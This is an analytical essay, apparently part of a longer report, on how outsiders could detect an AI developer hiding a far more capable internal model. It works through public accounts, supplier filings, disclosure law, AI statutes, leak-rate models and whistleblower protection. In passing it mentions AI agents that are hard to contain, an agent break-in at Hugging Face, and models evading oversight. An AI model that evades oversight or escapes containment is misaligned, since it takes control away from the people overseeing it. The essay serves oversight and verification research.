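An analyst who can only estimate how many chips a developer has may learn more from its accounts, because a company that sells shares to the public has to publish what it spends. That rule now applies to Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November in what Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) described as the largest public stock offering ever.

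Anthropic first had to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. A prospectus tells investors what the company earns, spends and owes, and what could go wrong. The SEC does not vouch for any of this, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". But auditors compare a listed company's yearly accounts with its contracts and payments, and an American chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. Accounts are therefore closer than press releases to Jervis's indices, although they track money rather than what a model can do.

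### What Anthropic's accounts show

The first prospectus, dated 26 October, covered the first half of 2026, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, while operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Sacra, an investment research site, puts computing and infrastructure costs at $9.86 billion for the third quarter and $18.81 billion for the first nine months. That leaves $8.95 billion for the first half, when serving customers cost $2.4 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The subtraction that gave such a wide range with chip counts now gives a single figure:

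computing not spent on serving customers = 8.95 − 2.4 ≈ $6.5 billion, or 73% of the total

That remainder includes all of Anthropic's research computing, the cost of running models for its own staff, and perhaps the cost of running them for free users, depending on how the company classifies it. It would also include the costs of training and running a hidden model, and nothing would distinguish them from the other costs.

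Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the same six months, but that is more than its whole computing bill, so the figure probably covers all research and development, including salaries. Accounts divide the same spending by purpose and by type, but they seldom show how much of each type went to each purpose. From 2027, a new American accounting rule will make companies split their expense lines into pay, depreciation and a few other categories, but rented computing is not one of them.

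One change in the third quarter looks like what an analyst would be searching for. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, a financial newsletter, points out that computing costs rose 77% from the second quarter while revenue rose only 47%. If computing had grown no faster than revenue, Anthropic would have spent $8.16 billion on it. The excess was:

9.86 − 5.56 × 1.467 ≈ $1.7 billion

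By the method used earlier for Grok 4, that would pay for one and a half training runs of the same size. But Anthropic gave the ordinary explanation that it had bought $5.0 billion of computing on short contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term deals. If the premium was about 50%, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion on long-term contracts, and the difference would account for the whole excess. Anthropic also lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts, so computing took a larger share of its revenue.

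The other lines that a hidden model might affect have innocent explanations too.

| Line in the accounts | Anthropic's figure | Possible effect of a hidden model | Innocent causes of the same change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion in the third quarter | Slower growth, as customers leave for better models | Stronger competitors, price cuts |
| Cost of serving customers | $2.4 billion in the first half | Slower growth, as chips move to research | More efficient models |
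| Research and development | Probably $9.7 billion in the first half | Faster growth | Higher pay, more experiments, failed training runs |
| Computing and infrastructure | $9.9 billion in the third quarter | Growth faster than revenue | Expensive short contracts |
| Future commitments | $895 billion at the end of September | More than sales seem to justify | Optimism about sales, a wish to secure cheaper supply |

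If all five moved in the suspicious direction at once, an analyst would have more reason for concern. But a company whose research was going badly could produce the same pattern, since it too would be spending more and losing customers.

The commitments are the best guide to what the company expects. Anthropic has promised to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors. About $213.8 billion of its total commitments either comes with a right to cancel or depends on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to raise money. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. The company expects to need a great deal of compute, but an investor can't tell how much is for customers and how much is for its own research.

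### Suppliers publish accounts too

A developer has little control over what its suppliers must disclose. SpaceX, which rents out AI chips, published its prospectus in June 2026. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes how the prospectus named Anthropic as a customer that would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $3,850 per chip. In October, Anthropic's prospectus gave newer terms, with payments rising to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity. At June's price per chip, that would rent about 800,000 chips, though the price and the type of chip may have changed.

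SpaceX's later reports don't name Anthropic but refer to a "Customer B", which provided 34.5% of third-quarter revenue, or $5.03 billion. Bloomberg reported in late October that Customer B was Anthropic. An outsider with both companies' accounts could have made a good guess at this, because Anthropic's show almost the same amount, $5.0 billion, for short-term computing.

American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. The rule is least useful for the largest suppliers. Amazon's sales are more than $700 billion a year, so a developer could pay it almost $70 billion without triggering the rule. Outsiders may not see the contract either. SpaceX told the SEC that it didn't have to file its agreements with Anthropic, because they were made in the ordinary course of business and either side could end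 them with 90 days' notice.

### Developers without public accounts

OpenAI was still raising money privately in November, and private American companies don't have to publish accounts, but some of its figures became public anyway. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 and that the *Financial Times* verified them. They showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft.

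Anthropic's figures also leaked while it was private. In August, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on documents for investors, that second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. The prospectus later confirmed this. A leaked figure for future spending changed before publication. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光* (龙), Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus that put the SpaceX deal at up to $84.5 billion, but the figure in the public version was $120.5 billion. Leaked accounts can be accurate, but outsiders can't count on getting them every quarter.

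A division of a large company can be harder to follow than a private developer. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, publishes detailed accounts, but it reports the cost of developing its general AI models among expenses it doesn't assign to any one business. DeepMind's British subsidiary files its own accounts, which mostly show payments from other parts of Alphabet at prices Alphabet can set. A hidden project costing $2 billion a quarter would be a fifth of Anthropic's computing bill, but at Alphabet it could be hard to notice in a much larger total.

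### Silence and half-truths

A prospectus must also describe the main risks to the business, and these descriptions can contain evidence of AI capability. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in October that its models "increasingly perform our research". In November the company added that its future models might soon reach its safety policy's threshold for research sped up by AI, which *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) describes as two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for the next models, and said it had not found that any existing model had reached the threshold.

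The Chinese news report *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (凤凰网, 2026) says Anthropic also admitted that it had failed to notice earlier accelerations in time. The report adds that sceptics may see the warning as advertising, since a prospectus is also meant to sell shares. A developer hiding a model would instead want to play down its progress, so outsiders need to know whether the law also punishes understatement.

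The Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) gives part of the answer. One of Macquarie's businesses stored heavy fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations shipping agency adopted a sulphur limit, effective in 2020, that threatened demand for this oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit with investors. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that SEC regulations required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its results.

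The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors cannot sue over a "pure omission" under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, even if another regulation required the company to disclose the missing fact. They can sue over a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. Telling his parents nothing is a pure omission, while telling them only that he had dessert is a half-truth.

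A listed developer that said nothing about its best internal model would therefore have a good defence against such a suit. But the SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules, and people who buy shares under a prospectus that leaves out a required fact can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. So hiding a model would be riskier while the developer was selling shares than a year later. Even during a sale, it isn't clear that any rule requires a company to list its unreleased models, and lawyers could argue that a hidden one was ordinary research.

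A company that has to write at length about its models can't easily stay completely silent. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue Facebook for warning that someone might misuse its users' data when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dropped it without a decision. By the appeals court's reasoning, a developer would mislead investors by warning that a future model might cross a threshold if an existing model already had. Anthropic would take an even greater risk by repeating its statement about its existing models if that statement had become false.

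A half-truth can also hide good news. In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled into an extraordinarily rich deposit in Ontario and kept quiet so that it could buy the surrounding land cheaply. When rumours appeared the following April, the company issued a press release calling them premature and possibly misleading, then announced a major discovery four days later. A federal appeals court accepted that the company had a good business reason for its silence, but a judge later found the press release misleading. A developer that hid a model to protect its lead could make the same argument for keeping quiet, but not for calling accurate rumours exaggerated.

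### Could a developer pay for secrecy?

A developer can raise money openly before it has anything to hide. Investors might refuse to fund a project they couldn't see, but their money goes to the company as a whole. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) then offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

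Anthropic also had positive cash flow, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts at $3.9 billion for the first half. That might not last if it stopped selling its best models, because about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use. Suppose a hypothetical developer starts with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and loses a fifth of it every quarter. Its costs stay at $15.5 billion a quarter, which is Anthropic's figure without a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations. After a year, its quarterly revenue would have fallen to $7 billion and its total shortfall would be about $22 billion. Paying Anthropic's existing commitments for the coming year could add another $30 billion. The developer would still have used only about a third of $146.6 billion.

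A rich developer could therefore afford a year of secrecy. Its investors would see revenue collapse, but they might not be able to change its plans. At Anthropic, for example, the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust appoints a majority of the board. A developer that released models only as good as its competitors' would have ordinary-looking accounts and need to spend much less of its savings.

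Trading could bring in more money if the hidden model was good at it. *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), by Gregory Zuckerman, estimates that Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund made more than $100 billion in trading profits over three decades, or more than $3 billion a year on average. That would cover only a small part of Anthropic's computing, which now costs about $39 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Jane Street, a much larger trading firm, earned about $20.5 billion from trading in 2024, which would cover about half. A developer would need a lot of capital to trade on that scale, and a listed developer would have to report the profits. An AI company that suddenly earned billions from shares and bonds would also attract attention.

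A government could fund a developer and help it keep the secret. Under a 1977 law, the head of a federal agency, acting with the president's authority, can direct a company in writing not to keep the usual accounting records on a national security matter. The company is then not liable for the gaps, though the law doesn't give it general permission to lie to investors. The cost would be a problem even for a government. America's national intelligence agencies had a budget of $76.5 billion in 2024, and Anthropic's computing alone would use half of that. The developer would also need good relations with its government. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic is still fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk.

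### What AI laws ask about internal models

A developer that wants investors' money has a reason to publish accounts, but AI laws apply to private companies too. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, the laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice require plans for managing the risks of internal use, as well as the reports on it mentioned earlier. These rules differ a good deal in what a developer has to report and to whom.

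California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later reinforcement learning, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a report on each new model before or when they release it, but they don't have to publish one for a model they never release.

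Two other duties apply even if the developer doesn't release the model. The developer must publish a safety framework that covers internal use, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

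An honest summary could tell officials a lot about a hidden model. But the law doesn't require it to include the model's name, test scores or amount of compute, and these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a much more useful risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable model internally, but this is a suggested standard for complying with the laws. The state also requires developers to report certain safety incidents, but a loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt or killed, so an accident like the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify.

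| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What the public can see | Safety framework, reports on released models | Much the same as in California | Summaries of some documents |
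| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Amendments in early 2026 brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act close to California's law. Both states face federal opposition, since a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

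European rules seem stricter than California's in some ways, but they may not cover a model used only internally. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself, and fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers. But the rules bind developers that put models on the European market, and they exempt research and development before that point. The law's introductory text says that the duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product, but the next sentence says that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer and the Commission could therefore disagree about whether the duties cover an internal model that poses systemic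 risk. The code of practice, which explains in detail how to comply, is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

Better training methods open another gap in the compute thresholds. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer two years ahead could use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that took its competitors 10²⁶. That is well below the American thresholds and barely above the European one. A leading developer would probably use more compute than that to get further ahead, so this gap would be more useful to a smaller company.

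A leading developer with a model above California's threshold could not lawfully hide the model's risks from the state. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. But the $1 million penalty is small, since Anthropic earns that much in less than eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The maximum European fine would be about $1 billion, based on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Shareholders could claim far more, since a 5% fall in the value of a $1.5 trillion company costs them $75 billion.

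California officials would also have to discover the lie. The state's law gives them no special power to inspect a developer's computers, so they would probably depend on an employee to tell them.

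## Would staff give the secret away?

Employees have already told reporters a good deal about models that the public can't use. Mills's Axios report of 24 November 2026 drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They described the companies' unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones, and said many employees no longer believed that anyone could release such models safely. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all.

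Neither company disputed the gap in its reply. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. The report therefore established that people at two leading developers were seriously discussing not releasing models, and that many well-placed people thought the gap was already large.

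The report could not establish how large the gap was between unreleased and public models. "Far more powerful" might mean four months ahead or fourteen, and the report gave no test scores to settle the question. Two of the unreleased models on METR's graph were only about three weeks ahead of public ones, though the sources may have had newer models in mind. The two dozen sources were also not independent, because colleagues use the same models and hear the same stories. Many were worried about safety, which gave them a reason to stress how strong the models were. The examples Mills cites, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the Hugging Face break-in, were already public.

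Both companies had also admitted having stronger unreleased models, so the sources added detail to a known fact. An employee of a company that denied having such a model would take a much bigger risk by revealing it.

### How quickly do secrets leak?

A simple formula gives the chance that at least one person leaks a secret:

P = 1 − exp(−pNt)

Here *p* is the chance that any one person leaks in a year, *N* is the number of people who know, and *t* is the time in years. The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak, they decide independently, and the risk stays constant. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, a secret known to 1,000 people has a 63% chance of leaking within a year, and one known to 50 people has a 5% chance.

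The formula simplifies one in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes wanted to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed. He estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders revealed, assuming that each had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

The first was PRISM, the NSA programme for collecting internet users' data that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes counted 30,000 people over six years, which gives a leak rate of about four in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate, from 6,700 people over 25 years. The third scandal, unsound forensic work at the FBI, involved only 500 people over six years, which gives a rate of about 250 in a million.

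All three rates are lower than the assumed one in a thousand, but Grimes chose figures that favoured the conspirators. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) objects that the number who knew might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the rate would be a hundred times higher, at about four in 10,000.

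A different objection is that the rates are too high. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, since nobody can count the ones that didn't. Hagen also relays an argument by the philosopher M Dentith that the people who exposed these scandals were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, revealed misconduct in the FBI's laboratory without having taken part in it. A developer's secret could therefore be exposed by staff who discover it as well as by those who were told.

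Robbins also found a calculus mistake that made the cumulative chance of exposure fall as conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this and left the main conclusions unchanged, because they assumed groups of constant size. Grimes's formula still never allows more than one expected leak a year, however many people know. For 1,000 people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a year, it gives a 47% chance of a leak within a year instead of 63%.

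The Axios report suggests a much higher rate for AI companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the technical staff of frontier AI companies in the thousands. If 5,000 people at OpenAI and Anthropic could have spoken to Axios, two dozen sources would be about one in 200. This estimate is very crude because some of the sources worked elsewhere and other employees may have talked to other reporters. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

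| People who know | 4 in a million (Grimes's lowest) | 1 in 4,000 (Grimes's highest) | 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | 1 in 200 (from the Axios report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 22% | 63% | 99% |

*Chance of at least one leak within a year*

The real rate also depends on what people stand to gain or lose. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving it. An engineer with valuable shares in the company has a lot to lose, and the hidden model may make those shares worth more. But a competitor might pay the same engineer a large sum to change jobs. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had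 offered some of the company's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An engineer who changed jobs and shared the secret would be telling a competitor, and the public might not find out.

Silence from staff is useful evidence only if outsiders have some idea how many people would know the secret. This estimate assumes that each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a year. An analyst who initially sees a 5% chance of concealment and hears nothing for a year should lower that to about 2% if 1,000 people would have known, but should barely change it if only 50 would have.

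### A secret that lasted 27 years

A small group can keep even an important discovery secret for decades. For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970, James Ellis of the British codebreaking agency GCHQ showed that this wasn't necessary if the recipient took part in the encryption. The recipient could send out one key for locking messages and keep another for unlocking them. This method, now called public-key cryptography, protects most online shopping and banking.

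In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls thinking of non-secret encryption in bed one night and proving within minutes that it was possible in theory. Because Ellis was weak in number theory, others had to find a practical method. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks proposed that the recipient multiply two large prime numbers and send out only the product. Anyone could use the product to encrypt a message, but reading the message required the two primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the product. Malcolm Williamson added another method two months later.

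Academics in America published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977 and became famous for them. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until December 1997. A historian complained that the papers it released were incomplete, but the NSA's tribute page, *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, accepts that the three men were first.

The secret partly leaked. Campbell reports in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* that Bobby Inman, a director of the NSA, claimed in a speech that the agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Whitfield Diffie, one of the American inventors, heard of the remark in the early 1980s. But Inman offered no proof and credited the wrong agency, and the public learned nothing more for well over a decade.

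Outsiders don't know how many people knew the secret. Campbell says that GCHQ and the NSA circulated classified technical journals among their staff and probably shared the idea with each other. If 50 people knew for 27 years, a leak rate of one in a thousand per person per year would give a 74% chance of exposure. So GCHQ may have been lucky, or its staff may have been much less likely to talk than that rate assumes. They worked in closed communities, often for their whole careers, and could go to prison for talking. Using this case to estimate leak rates would be the opposite mistake to Grimes's, because it means choosing a secret that lasted.

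GCHQ's secret was also easier to keep than a hidden model would be. It was an idea on paper, and according to Campbell the agency hardly used it. By 1976 Williamson doubted the whole theory and wanted help from someone who knew more number theory, but he couldn't ask the world's experts. A hidden model needs data centres and people to direct it, though its owner might need less outside help because it could ask the model, and a developer with a one-year lead doesn't need to keep its secret for 27 years.

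### When AI does the work

The number of people who have to know may fall as AI takes over more of the research. A few dozen senior researchers could set goals for thousands of AI agents, which don't go home, change jobs or meet reporters. The company can read everything the agents write and erase their memories. It could also use AI to watch its human staff more closely than a security department could. Under the earlier assumptions, cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 50 would reduce the chance of a leak within six months from 39% to 2.5%.

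But a company with 1,000 insiders can't simply turn itself into one with 50. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, and if they lost access to a model like that, they would wonder why. Other employees would know about the model indirectly, perhaps because they allocate chips or approve large bills. A company could lay off the people it no longer needed, but they would leave with what they already knew.

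Staff who aren't told the secret may also try to find out what the insiders know. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes a former product engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder to capture executives' confidential conversations about the company's AI. If the accusation is true, at least one member of staff was willing to risk prison to hear what the executives knew.

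Each person in a smaller group might also be more likely to talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out in its notes that people inside a secret AI project may report it because they fear it themselves. If the remaining 50 each had a yearly leak rate of one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the chance of a leak within a year would be 39%. But the company would probably choose the 50 people it trusted most.

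AI agents might also leak the secret, deliberately or by accident. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) notes that a developer can inspect and alter an agent's internals, which an employer can't do with a human worker. A developer that noticed an agent trying to contact the authorities could presumably retrain it. But developers don't have complete control of their agents, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and the sources in the Axios report said the newest models were hard to contain even in tests. An agent might therefore expose the project without meaning to, although outsiders would then have to identify it.

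Agents also leave detailed records, and one unhappy employee with access could copy them. Scher adds that inspectors monitoring AIs that do research would face fewer legal and moral objections than if they monitored people. But these AIs can be copied, and Scher considers them much harder to detect than human researchers. As AI replaces people, more of the evidence moves onto the company's own computers, where only its staff or an inspector can see it.

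The argument is stronger as a forecast than as a description of 2026. In June, Scher wrote that people were still important to frontier research, but expected this to change within several years. Until then, a developer that cut its research staff to 50 would probably lose some of the speed it was trying to protect.

### Departures, hiring and bets

Even if staff say nothing, outsiders can still watch what they do. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, who returned five days later. Many people guessed that the directors had seen something frightening. Reuters then reported that several researchers had warned the board about a possible breakthrough in a project called Q*, whose model could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters couldn't check how good the model was.

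The report was partly right. Q* was an early stage of the work that led to o1, so staff had given outsiders a hint of that model near the start of its ten months of secrecy. But outsiders learned little from the hint about the model's ability, and Altman's dismissal was a poor clue to it. Lawyers who reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the board had lost trust in him and had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development.

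Ordinary departures are even harder to interpret. Researchers leave to earn more, to start companies, or because they disagree with their managers, and staff at a newly listed company may become rich enough to retire. If the chance of several senior people leaving in a given quarter were 40% at a company with a hidden model and 30% at a company without one, their departures would favor a hidden model by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. A departure might even count slightly against a hidden model, because a researcher who joins a competitor probably doesn't believe the old employer is about to win. But the researcher may not have known about the old employer's best model.

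Former employees aren't always free to explain why they left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the demand after the news site Vox revealed it. But most whistleblowers make their first report while they still work for the organisation, as at least 77% of those in Beri and Baker's sample did.

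Changes in hiring can have innocent explanations. A company whose hidden model did the work of junior engineers might hire fewer of them, but so might a company that used public models well or was short of money. Total staff numbers could keep rising even as junior hiring fell, because a growing business needs people to sell its products and run its data centres.

Bets by staff may seem more promising, since people who risk their own money have a reason to be right. Early in 2026 OpenAI told employees that it had fired a colleague for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events (Slashdot, *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, relaying *Wired*). According to Gizmodo, the data firm Unusual Whales identified 77 suspicious bets on OpenAI from 60 accounts, including some on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator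 Sora.

In another case, Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with making more than $1.2 million on the prediction market Polymarket. They allege that he used unpublished Google data to bet on the most searched-for people of 2025. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

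Neither case involved a hidden capability. A prediction market needs a question whose answer will eventually become public, such as whether a company will release a model by June. If the company doesn't plan to release its hidden model, an insider can profit by betting against a launch, but outsiders would probably read the bet as pessimism about the company's progress.

Share trading would provide even less evidence. An employee who knew that the company had a huge secret lead would want to keep any shares, and outsiders wouldn't notice that decision. Directors and senior officers of listed American companies have to report their trades within two business days, but ordinary engineers don't. Staff who do sell may simply want to buy a house or avoid having all their savings in one company.

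An insider could also trade another company's shares. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, a former employee of the drug company Medivation, liable for insider trading after Panuwat used news of Medivation's upcoming sale to bet on a similar company. Someone who knew about a hidden model might similarly buy shares in a chipmaker. Regulators could trace the purchase if they knew to look for it, but other investors would see only one more order for a popular stock.

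### What would make a whistleblower believable?

If an employee wrote online that the company's AI had begun to improve itself, the post would be one of many similar claims. Readers would have to decide whether the author was an insider who understood the evidence, and whether the company had planted the story. Without support, such a claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should barely change readers' estimate of whether the AI is improving itself.

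Hagen objects that Grimes's model assumes any leak exposes the secret. This assumption matters in the model's own cases. Between 1992 and 1997, Whitehurst's superiors ignored several hundred letters he sent them about the FBI's forensic work. Reporters could confirm the Tuskegee story once someone pointed it out because the researchers had published their work in medical journals, and Snowden had the NSA's own documents.

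Documents would help an AI whistleblower too. Logs of the model doing research would be stronger evidence than a memo praising it, and a large, consistent set of internal messages would be harder to fake than a single page. But AI has made convincing forgeries much easier to produce, so outsiders would want evidence they could check without trusting the documents.

The model's own work could provide this. Outsiders could choose new problems that no public model can solve, and the employee could return with solutions that mathematicians or a computer could check. Success would be strong evidence that the employee had access to an unusually capable model, though not proof of which company owned it or how far ahead it was. Showing more than the usual lead of a few months would require problems that competitors' unreleased models couldn't solve either, and the competitors would have to help choose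 them.

An official with legal powers may need much less from an employee. The name of the project, the data centre that runs it and the names of two colleagues who know about it could be enough for investigators to find the rest. But Baker and colleagues warn that a potential whistleblower may not know enough to recognise a violation. An engineer who sees only one part of a project might believe it was ordinary research.

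An agency can overlook even a good tip. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in 2024 and only 47 whistleblowers received awards, though some awards were for tips from earlier years. At least 40% of the whistleblowers in their sample had doubted that anyone would act on their information. All 30 cases in the sample were successes, so people with stronger doubts may have stayed silent.

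The cases also suggest how long a warning might take. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, but half of those first reports went to someone inside the organisation. Continuous wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. If a developer needed to hide its model for only six months, that time could easily pass while an employee was still trying to raise the alarm internally.

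### What protection does the law give?

At least 57% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and at least 20% lost their jobs unfairly. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that some American laws only let whistleblowers sue after retaliation, while others also offer a reward. It names trade secrecy as another possible obstacle. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they are reporting a suspected crime or other breach of the law, and building a very capable model and telling nobody is not in itself illegal.

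California's SB 53 gives some AI workers more specific protection. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues that its work poses "a specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may leave out the engineers who train a model and the accountants who handle its bills. It also doesn't cover anyone who goes to a reporter, as the sources in the Axios report did.

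*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that a similar test in federal law would be hard to meet because experts disagree about how dangerous powerful AI is and when the danger will arrive. An employee may therefore not be able to prove a "substantial and specific danger" before anything has gone wrong. One proposal would instead protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. The paper also finds it unclear how far existing law would protect staff if the government ran the project, and people who leak classified information can go to prison.

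European law is broader. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI law, and in some circumstances they protect people who go to the press. But they are most useful to staff who work in Europe, and the leading American developers do much of their research elsewhere. A whistleblower would also have to argue that the AI law applied to a model the company used only internally, which is in doubt.

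An employee of a listed company may be safer reporting that it lied to investors than reporting that its model is dangerous. American securities law protects staff who report suspected fraud and pays them 10–30% of the money collected if their information leads to a large enough penalty. Scher says the SEC has paid out more than $2 billion in such awards since 2010. An Anthropic employee who knew that the company's prospectus contained a false statement about its models could report it under this law. There might be no fraud to report if the company had said nothing misleading.

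Governments can seek information from staff rather than wait for volunteers. Scher suggests requiring at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that the company is doing no banned research. If a similar statement covered undisclosed models, a company hiding one would have to either tell the signatories or find five employees who didn't know. Inspectors could also interview staff. Baker and colleagues recommend giving every employee an interview of the same length, so that the company can't tell who said something important.

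A small circle of insiders would be hard to find by chance. If 50 of a company's 1,000 employees knew about a hidden model and inspectors interviewed 20 people at random, the chance of meeting at least one insider would be:

1 − (1 − 50 ÷ 1,000)²⁰ ≈ 64%

Interviewing 60 employees at random would give about a 95% chance of reaching at least one insider. But if each insider had only a one-in-ten chance of telling the truth, the chance that no insider did so in those 60 interviews would be about 74%. Even interviewing all 1,000 employees would leave about a 0.5% chance that none did.

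## What does secrecy itself reveal?

To keep its staff quiet, a company needs locked rooms, restricted computer accounts and rules about what people may publish. Outsiders sometimes notice these precautions even when they learn nothing about what it is protecting. In 1942 a Soviet physicist inferred that a secret bomb project existed from little more than a gap in the physics journals.

### The physics papers that stopped

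In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without anything hitting them. Their detector kept registering fission after they removed the neutron source. They announced the result that summer in the American journal *Physical Review*. A year later Germany invaded, Soviet nuclear research stopped, and Flerov began training as an air force engineer.

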